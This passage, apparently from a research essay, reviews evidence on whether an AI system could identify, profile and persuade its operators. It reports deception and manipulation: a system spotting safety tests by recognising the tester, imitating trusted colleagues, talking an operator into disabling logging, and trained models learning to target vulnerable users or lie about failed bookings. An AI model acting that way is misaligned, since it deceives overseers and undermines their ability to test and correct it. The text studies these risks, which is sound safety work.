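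Two results support this arithmetic. When Desai and colleagues told Fable 5.2 to choose from the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 picked the right name about nine times in ten when that name was on the list. In the test that matched LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts, the share of people found at 90% precision rose from 55% with 89,000 candidates to 90% with ten.

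The comparison favors the system in one way, because it already had information about many of the reviewers' work from their published papers. A list of 30 strangers' names helps little unless the system also has information about them, such as their roles, their hours or how they write. A workplace assistant may well have access to some of this, and records of earlier conversations would add more.

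A superhuman reader often wouldn't need to infer who wrote a text. In an early run, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Code to identify the writer of a text by the account's owner, and its answer quoted the owner's email address. They therefore removed account details from later tests. Most operators also log in under their own names or leave their names in file paths and code. Recognising them from their prose matters mainly when they want to pass as someone else.

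For example, a system could detect a safety test by recognising the tester. Suppose one message in 100 is a test, but half of the messages from a certain researcher are. A system that recognises this researcher writing as an invented customer can raise its estimate that it is being tested from 1% to 50%. That is 6.6 bits of evidence about intent, even if the message looks ordinary. Nobody in these studies tried this, and a team could prevent it by having unfamiliar people write the tests or by reusing real messages.

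### What a name adds

A reader who can name the writer of a text can look up public records about them, and those records can hold far more information about the writer than the text does. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the extra information comes from the records. If the writer of the message about the failed run has argued about elections under their own name for ten years, the reader can learn their politics from those arguments. Other public records may show where they went to school, whom they have quarrelled with and what they have said about AI.

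Identifying an author helps a reader most when the author has published a lot, and those authors are also the easiest to identify. Fable 5.2 named the author of every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. Even if a system could name somebody who has only ever posted five comments, it would learn little more about them, because it would have only those comments to read.

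A reader who overestimates somebody's agreeableness may be only slightly wrong, but one who names the wrong person attributes that person's job, home town and opinions to the writer. The mistake may matter less if the two people are similar. When Piper tested Claude on text by a friend who has little writing online, it named two of that friend's close friends, who were in the same chat group and probably share many of her views.

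Knowing who someone is may also help a system to imitate them. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to imitate 166 forum users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments. They gave it each person's username and forum, and asked for two comments in that person's style. For 45% of the users, Opus 5.5 later attributed at least one of the imitations to the right user. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not convince the person's colleagues. If they did, a manipulator could write to an operator in the style of somebody the operator trusts.

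### People who are hard to identify

People who have published little under their own name are still fairly safe from a reader with only one text. Piper's friends without substantial public writing went unnamed. But even a wrong answer can narrow the search. A reader that can place the writer in a particular circle of 50 people has about 27 of the 33 bits needed to name them, and somebody who knows the circle may be able to identify the writer.

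The people who run and test advanced AI systems are easier to identify from their writing than most people, because many of them publish papers, review for conferences such as ICML or post on programming forums, where Fable 5.2 did best. Senior researchers are also easier to identify. Six researchers supplied unpublished reviews, and Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior and 23% of those by the other four.

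An operator's messages to an AI system are harder to identify than their reviews. A request to restart a failed run is shorter, contains fewer opinions and leaves less room for style. If the operator has another AI write it, little of their own prose remains. An operator who has never published anything and writes fifty words at a time would be among the hardest people to name from text alone, but their employer's staff list could reduce the information needed to identify them to 5 bits.

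## Longer exchanges: asking questions and keeping records

Operators rarely send an AI system just one message, and someone who works with one every day for six months may send it several thousand messages. A defender of the threat models could therefore accept every limit on short texts and still argue that those limits hardly matter in practice. A system in conversation can also ask questions, which a reader of old Reddit comments can't do.

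### What a question is worth

Suppose an operator works at one of eight equally likely offices, so finding the right one takes 3 bits. One message in twenty contains a clue that identifies the office, such as a remark about a local holiday. On average, a system that only reads gains 0.15 bits per message and needs twenty messages to find the office. A system that asks yes-or-no questions can gain a full bit from each reply if each question splits the remaining offices in half, so it needs only three questions.

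A question with more possible answers can reveal even more. The writer of the message about the failed run needs numbers for nine o'clock. If the eight offices are all in different time zones, the answer to "How many hours do we have?" would supply all 3 bits at once, and the question sounds helpful. The data-processing inequality still holds, because the added information comes from a new message, on a subject the system chose, rather than from the old one.

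The gain depends on honest answers. If people answer a yes-or-no question falsely one time in five, its value drops from 1 bit to 0.28 bits.

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, measured the benefit of asking. In their experiment, 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, without knowing the purpose of the study. GPT-4 then rated each person's Big Five traits from the transcript, and the researchers compared its ratings with a 60-statement questionnaire. The results depended on the chatbot's instructions:

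| Chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Range across traits | Bits per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw out the user's personality without letting on | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.01 |

By the earlier formula for converting correlations to bits, steering the conversation yielded about sixteen times as much information as only helping the user. People found the steered chats as natural and pleasant as the ones in which the chatbot was only getting to know them. A stronger model might ask better questions, but the correlations were in much the same range in the small study of chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash described earlier.

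The bottom row of the table, where the AI just does its job, is the closest to an operator's ordinary work. In that case, the AI learns almost nothing about personality from 15 messages.

### Chatbots that fish for facts

Staab and colleagues tried the same approach on facts about people. They told GPT-4 to be an engaging conversation partner and secretly find out the user's age, sex and where they lived. Before each reply, it wrote a private summary of what it had worked out and planned what to ask next. Another copy of GPT-4 played the user, with an invented profile and instructions not to reveal any of the three facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 different profiles, the chatbot was right 59% of the time (60% on place, 50% on age and 68% on sex).

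The team used simulated users because testing real people would have raised serious ethical problems. But the result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the user's answers and interpreted them, so stereotypes shared by the two copies could produce correct guesses. If GPT-4 associates a certain hobby with women of sixty, a simulated woman of that age will mention the hobby and the chatbot will guess her age and sex from it. Real people may also get bored or suspicious, or change the subject. But unlike the simulated users, most real people have no instructions to hide their age, so they might be easier to read.

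Two years later, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with 502 real people. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot and revealed almost nothing about themselves. Others talked to one of three chatbots that sought personal details. The first asked bluntly, the second dealt with the user's request before asking, and the third also offered sympathy and told short stories about other people's experiences. More than 90% of the people who talked to one of these three disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who saw a voluntary form.

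The blunt chatbot and the one that helped before asking collected the most details, but many of these were false. Zhan and colleagues confirmed 40 cases of invented information, mostly by comparing what people typed with what they had already told the recruitment company. In 33 of these cases, the person had talked to one of these two chatbots, compared with 4 for the sympathetic chatbot and 3 for the ordinary one. One user of the blunt chatbot said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer details, but they were apparently more accurate, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

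These participants were chatting about careers and family, where personal questions are normal. An operator would probably find it odd if a coding assistant asked about their siblings. A manipulator would do better to ask questions that fit the work, such as who else has to approve a change. The answers would reveal little about the operator's character, but they may be more useful to the manipulator than a personality profile.

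### Why a thousand messages are not a thousand clues

A system that asks no questions can still collect a person's messages over time. Averaging over them removes errors that change from one message to the next, such as judging a calm person anxious because they wrote on a bad day. It doesn't remove errors that repeat, so a model that mistakes bluntness for disagreeableness will keep doing so however many messages it reads. Repeated errors also limited the gain from pooling people's texts to infer their politics.

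The diary study described earlier gives enough information to estimate the effect. Psychologists have a standard formula for how reliability grows when a test gets longer. If one entry has reliability ρ, then the average over *n* entries has:

Reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With the earlier estimate of about 0.13 for ρ, and if further entries resembled the first 15, the study's figures would develop like this:

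| Diary entries | Reliability of the ratings | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 |

After a few hundred entries, reading more would not change the model's rating, which would still differ from the questionnaire score. The difference comes from what the diarists never write about, the model's consistent mistakes, and errors in the questionnaire.

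### A running estimate inside the model

A model might also build up an estimate of the person it is talking to without stating it. Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such an estimate inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023. They had language models play users of a given age, sex, education and social class, then trained linear probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to recognise each trait from the chatbot's internal activity. On new role-played conversations, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With 19 real users, they were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all the turns, the probes were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

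Later work makes the higher figures look much less impressive. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a program that only counts words and short strings of letters and involves no language model at all. On the same kind of role-played conversations, it did about as well as the probes:

| Trait | Word-counting program | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Sex | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 97% | 96% |
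| Social class | 96% | 97% |

The wording of the conversations revealed the answers, so the probes' scores can't show that Llama had formed any representation of its user. It may have formed one, but showing this would require conversations whose wording makes the answers less obvious.

Invented users are probably too easy a test in general. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that reached 100% accuracy on users' self-introductions. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user, then tested them on natural conversations. The F1 score fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4 in three small open models. The test scored the probes against the model's own inferences about the user, so even a perfect probe would have reproduced any errors in those inferences.

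*What gives you away*, a post about a replication of Chen's probes, shows how such an estimate can be lopsided. The probe put a 94% probability on "male" for a neutral message. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, while "mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. Each phrase shifted the odds by a factor of about sixteen, or 4 bits, but the probe already leaned strongly toward "male". This may be why Chen's probes did worse on women. A longer record should help here, because a few more clues of the same strength would outweigh the initial lean.

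### Two hours of interview

The best evidence on what a lot of material can add comes from attempts to predict people's answers to new questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, and did so again two weeks later. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read what was known about each person and predicted their answers to 150 of the survey's questions:

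| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts (age, sex, politics and so on) | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People contradicted themselves on about a fifth of the questions when asked again, so no reader could be expected to get them all right. An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a percentage of people's own consistency, not of all answers. On that scale, predictions based on the interview now reach 87%, while always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%. The interview therefore closes about half the gap between knowing nothing about a person and asking them again.

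A small part of the material was enough to produce most of this gain. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. The remaining text still covered many parts of the person's life, and 1,300 words about a single subject would probably have been less useful. Accuracy was 68.7% when a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript, so the model here relied much more on what people said than on how they said it.

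The same study reports a correlation of 0.83 between personality predictions from the interview and people's questionnaire scores, far above the 0.3 or so in other studies. But Park and colleagues measure something different. They calculate correlations across questions within each person rather than across people, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a reader who gave everybody the same typical profile would still get a high correlation. Predictions from demographic facts alone had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, no smaller than if the model had predicted the average for everyone. The interview reduced the error to 0.57. When people answered the questionnaire a second time, their own error was 0.30.

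The test most relevant to manipulation may be the five games that participants played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with or entrust to another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview were off by 0.28 on average. Predicting that everybody would make the average choice gave the same error, and predictions from demographic facts were off by 0.27. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible, but the two-hour interview did not help the model make them. Park and colleagues suggest that people describe their values in interviews without revealing how they act when something is at stake.

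### Digital twins and chat histories

Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person, in 19 new studies on less familiar subjects, such as hiring algorithms and sharing news articles. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality. Collecting each person's answers took about two and a half hours. The studies compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes. Across people, the correlation between the twins' responses and their humans' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for models that knew only 14 demographic facts. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, the demographic models 0.746 and random answers 0.629.

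The questions probably explain much of the difference from Park's result. Park's interviewees directly stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten, even after the team had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Peng's twins had to predict reactions to things that the people they simulated had mostly never discussed. Newer models may also make better use of the material. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's checks with Claude Opus 5.5, simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with the real person on 61% and with the generic simulation on 75%.

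Like Peng's 500 answers, months of an operator's messages allow good predictions about similar material, but a manipulator wants to know how the operator would react to something new.

Two studies have used people's real ChatGPT histories. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, condensed each person's history into a 20-line summary and had a model use it to choose films, books or podcasts for them. The model's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the 348 people's own choices. The study measured variety, not how well the model guessed what people would choose, but it illustrates a risk of relying on a profile, which keeps what is typical of a person and drops the exceptions.

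Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 users, or about 93 each. They trained a model on some users' chats and personality questionnaires to infer the Big Five traits of others. For the trait it inferred best, the model was 61% accurate, according to Vijestko's *AI can predict user personality from conversation* (2026), and it did better with longer histories. How much information 61% accuracy gives depends on how many levels each trait was divided into. Two equally common levels would give about 0.04 bits, and three would give about 0.23, roughly as much as a correlation of 0.5.

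### What operators give away

An AI system can learn about its operators from the work they give it, even though they seldom tell it much about themselves. Their instructions can reveal deadlines, priorities and who reports to whom. They share code, and documents that may describe the whole team. When they correct the system's work, they show what they check and what they let pass. A system with a memory feature can carry this information from one conversation to the next, but one without it starts again each time unless somebody gives it the old logs.

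Facts that a single clue can settle should become easier to infer as messages accumulate. If one message in 200 reveals the operator's home town, the chance that at least one has done so is 10% after 20 messages, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. The same probably applies to family, former employers, strong political views and matching an operator to an online profile. Age takes longer to infer, but many people will eventually mention a memory that can be dated.

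The accuracy of personality estimates should level off much earlier, as in the diary estimate, especially since work messages show only one side of a person. An AI that steered the conversation could partly overcome this limit if it found questions that wouldn't seem strange to an operator. Old messages are weak evidence of an operator's present intent, but a long record can show how often that operator runs tests.

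The system can observe habits directly. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with a record of somebody's everyday computer use predicted their later behaviour well. A coding assistant has part of such a record. If an operator has approved 36 of its last 40 small changes within seconds, the assistant can expect them to approve a similar change about 90% of the time, without knowing anything about their personality. But if none of those changes touched the logging, they are much weaker evidence about the logging change needed in the earlier example, because the writer of that message mentioned the logging precisely because it was an exception.

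## Persuasion trials: whether knowing the person helps

An inferred trait is useful to a manipulator only if it suggests an approach that works better than the one they would use on anyone. Researchers can measure this difference by asking a language model to persuade people, giving it information about only some of them, and comparing how much each group's views change. Nearly all of these trials give the model true information, usually from a survey, so they show what a reader would gain if it inferred those facts without error.

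### Debates with and without a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence that having a profile of a person helps to persuade them. In the study, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against another participant or against GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

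| Opponent | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent afterwards, compared with a human who had no profile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | 81% higher | 26% to 161% higher |
| GPT-4 without them | 22% higher | 16% lower to 77% higher |
| Human with the six facts | 16% lower | 42% lower to 23% higher |

Odds that are 81% higher mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of comparisons with a human, leaving out ties. The same conversion gives 55% for GPT-4 without the facts, so the profile seems to have helped a good deal. But the evidence for this difference is thin, because GPT-4 had only 150 debates with the facts and 150 without. If the facts were useless, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 25. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, GPT-4 with a profile had no statistically significant advantage over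 a human.

The rules of the debate may also have made the profile unusually valuable. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left room for perhaps one argument. They suspect that the profile helped GPT-4 choose which issues to raise, because its style was much the same with and without the profile. Choosing well matters more when there is room for only one argument than when there is room for many.

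Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, let models say much more, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Each of 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it. Others had training that also drew on nine facts about the person, such as age and party. On a 100-point scale of agreement, personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved people's opinions by about 9 points.

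The models without a profile could still read what people typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about a person in advance. Somebody who objects that a tax would hurt pensioners, for example, has told the model which worry to address. Learning about people during the conversation may be worth more. The same team found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from responding to the individual, but a conversation also has room for more arguments. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message on controversial American issues.

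### Opposite results in 2024

Two earlier papers had reached opposite conclusions. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people, such as one iPhone advertisement for somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for somebody "reserved and quiet". The researchers checked whether people favoured the text written for their own type. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

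Matching worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness, but never for agreeableness. This casts some doubt on the earlier example, in which the AI chose its appeal to suit an operator's agreeableness. However, none of the texts mentioned altruism or getting on with others, which may be what agreeable people respond to.

In most of these studies, the researchers could not tell whether people liked the matching text or disliked the mismatched one. Their last study avoided this problem by comparing tailored advertisements with generic ones, using 297 people whose personality scores they already had. Participants said how much they would pay for each product, but did not buy anything. Those who saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who saw a generic one. For a pair of Nike trainers, the difference was $5 and not statistically significant.

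Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured how messages written by GPT-4 changed people's political opinions. The 8,587 American participants read either a message of about 200 words on one of four issues or, in a comparison group, nothing. A generic message raised support by 6.2 points, a message based on true facts about the person by 4.8, and a message based on false facts by 3.1. Among the three kinds of message, only the difference between the generic ones and those based on false facts was statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the person worked no better than giving it one.

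Teeny and Matz objected that simple demographic facts are too crude, and that tailoring needs psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that party, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns actually have this information. They agreed that their result did not show that personalisation is useless. In the original paper, they had suggested that GPT-4's picture of what a religious Democrat thinks, for example, might be a stereotype. If so, the model had the right facts about people but made wrong inferences about what would persuade them. A manipulator could fail in the same way even after reading an operator perfectly.

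The two teams also measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. People can find a message appealing or persuasive without changing their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also supports matching, but it too reports how persuasive people found political advertisements that suited their level of openness, not whether the advertisements changed their opinions.

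Later work has not resolved the conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 7 studies with 17,422 participants, but only one of the studies explicitly used personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describe the evidence as mixed. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) investigates whether the subject of the message explains some of the inconsistency. For instance, a message about a weekend in Rome gives a writer more to adapt than one about a pair of trainers.

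Another reason for caution is that none of the trials that directly compared persuasion with and without a profile used a model newer than the leading ones of early 2025. Today's models may be better at choosing an argument to suit a person.

### What remains when the profile is a guess

A system that has to infer a trait will sometimes be wrong, and the approach it chooses may then work worse than a generic one. Let *p* be the chance that the inference is right, *b* the gain over a generic message when the tailored message fits, and *c* the loss when it doesn't. The average gain from tailoring is:

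Expected gain = *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

If a personality guess correlates at 0.3 with the truth, the probability *p* that a message tailored to it fits the person is about 0.6. If a message that fits gains 2 points and one that doesn't loses 2 points, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points. A reader that was always right would gain 2 points, so an ordinary personality guess provides only a fifth of the possible benefit in this example. Tailoring helps only if *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the gain from a message that fits and *c* is the loss from one that doesn't. This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal.

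Trials that compare generic messages with messages written for both right and wrong profiles measure *b* and *c*. The 2024 experiment on political messages was one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two more. Each participant read six short posts on behalf of cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a real bonus of ten cents between the charities and themselves. Some posts suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a very different person, and some were generic.

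In the first trial, with 658 people, posts tailored to the right profile raised no more money than generic posts. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to the wrong profile. But people in the second trial rated GPT-4.5's generic posts as persuasive as its correctly tailored ones, and rated its wrongly tailored posts as clearly less persuasive.

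| Measure | Gain from a right profile (*b*) | Loss from a wrong one (*c*) | Expected gain when 60% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, points of opinion | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Hackenburg and Margetts, points of support | −1.4 | 3.1 | −2.1 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second trial, percentage points of the bonus | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second trial, rating of GPT-4.5's posts out of 7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

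The measured values are uncertain. In the second row, for instance, the true effect of a right profile could easily be zero or slightly positive, though tailoring based on guesses would still lose 1.2 points if that effect were zero. The wrong profiles were also further from the truth than most real mistakes would be. For example, Caffier and colleagues might show a religious, conservative man of 60 a post written for a young, liberal woman with no religion. A real reader would usually get some of these traits right, so its mistakes should do less harm than the table suggests.

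A manipulator can also do better by tailoring only when it is confident. Suppose a reader is 90% accurate on a fifth of people and 52.5% accurate on the rest, which averages 60%, and that a tailored message gains 2 points over a generic one if it fits and loses 4 if it doesn't. Tailoring to everybody would lose 0.4 points per person on average. Tailoring only to the easy fifth and sending everyone else the generic message would gain 0.28. This requires the reader to identify which of its guesses are good, and earlier results suggest that models can often do this for political leaning and authorship.

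### Persuading people without reading them

In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to "Be as persuasive as you can". This gain was about five times the gain from personalisation. Across the strategies they tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change. Another strategy, moral reframing, depends on understanding the listener because it presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. It worked less well than the basic instruction.

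When GPT-4o used the fact-based strategy, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But making things up did not seem to be what persuaded people, since a Llama model explicitly told to invent information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no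 better than debaters who had received coaching. Understanding each listener better should have helped most when replies were short, so the AI's lead probably came from how much information it could supply.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding of the listener more directly, using a game. The persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only if the new facts made another proposal better by its own values. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see those values and what the target already knew. When o3 had to find these out, it did no better than chance, even though the program answered questions truthfully. Human players did moderately well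 in both versions.

When the targets were people, o3 persuaded more of them than human players did, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 had information about the target's values or opinions. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can work without a model of the listener's mind. Their result also shows that a system may fail to ask the questions it needs to, even when the answers would teach it a lot. Since o3 dates from 2025, newer models may plan such questions better.

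A manipulator can also draft several replies and send only the most promising one. In one experiment in the 2025 trials, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and leading commercial models about 0.6 points more persuasive. The listener saw only the chosen reply, so the rejected drafts could not arouse suspicion.

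Trying several approaches on the operator is riskier. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance that the operator reports it, and the AI keeps going until one or the other happens. It will succeed one time in three (10 / (10 + 20)). If tailoring raised the chance of success per attempt to 12%, the overall chance would rise to 37.5%, but if it instead halved the chance of a report, the overall chance would be 50%.

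These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how persuasion trials could underestimate how much knowing a person helps. As the earlier argument about con artists suggests, it may help mainly by revealing what the person would find suspicious. The participants in these trials had nobody to report the AI to, so the trials can't measure that benefit.

A chatbot might also persuade people by gaining their trust, without any insight into who they are. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), more than 60% of participants in one experiment said they had made a personal connection with the chatbot after a single role-play conversation. Whether such feelings change what people do is less clear. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's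 trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

Those were short encounters with strangers. A coding assistant can earn an operator's trust just by doing good work for six months, and the operator may then check its work less.

### Models that learned whom to target

The trials above mostly report averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly the gain from personalisation in the largest trial.

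Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to pick out such people without being told to. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Some users approved when it encouraged them, and the rest approved when it gave responsible advice. The background provided with each conversation implied either that the user was gullible and dependent on the therapist or that they made their own decisions.

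Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change, presumably because they rarely contained the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. A company could therefore train a model that manipulates a small minority of its users and see nothing wrong in its average results.

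The model had an easier task than it would have with real operators. Language models played all the users, and another model wrote the background with instructions to imply the trait. The results held when susceptible users were not described as gullible, but the background still contained a reliable cue. The tests on real writing showed that people seldom give such clear evidence of their character. The only penalty for a wrong guess was also a mild one, a thumbs-down.

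Williams and colleagues also point out that much of the feedback used to train models comes from paid annotators, about whom the model usually knows nothing. The model can then learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. But annotators who chat with the model themselves may reveal something about themselves in their messages, as may operators who test a model by talking to it.

### From an opinion scale to a broken rule

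A participant in a persuasion trial who moves a slider from 40 to 50 on a question about tax faces no consequences, while an operator who switches off logging may lose their job. The operator may also have been trained to recognize manipulation, and can ask a colleague before agreeing. Trial participants usually have no warning about manipulation, and the researchers pay them to take part.

Effects seem to weaken when people have more to lose. In one of the 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues, 320 people rated matched messages as more effective, but did not say they would pay or donate significantly more. Yet in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. However, most people approve of giving to a children's charity, whereas an operator who breaks a safety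 rule has to do something they know they shouldn't.

Many people can also change sides even when the average shift in opinion is modest. In the same experiments, 48% of participants who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. Many people had probably never had to defend a view on these policies. An operator who knows why the logging rule exists has better reasons to resist persuasion, and persuading one person may not be enough if a second has to approve the change.

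In other ways, an operator may be easier to persuade than a stranger in a survey. In one of the 2025 trials, only 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained a month after the conversations. That loss would matter to a political campaign, but an operator only has to stay persuaded long enough to approve a change. Unlike survey participants, operators also depend on the system to explain its own work.

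A closer test would have an AI try to get trained staff to break a rule, and would give the AI information about only half of them. The staff would face a real penalty for breaking the rule and have someone to report the AI to. None of the trials described here did this, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does measure behaviour separately from belief.

An AI may not need to persuade the operator to break a rule if it can hide that the rule is being broken. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant's booking tool had failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

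The lie worked because users could not see what the tool had done. If an AI calls a change to the logging "routine", operators who don't look at the change will believe it for the same reason, whether they are anxious or confident.
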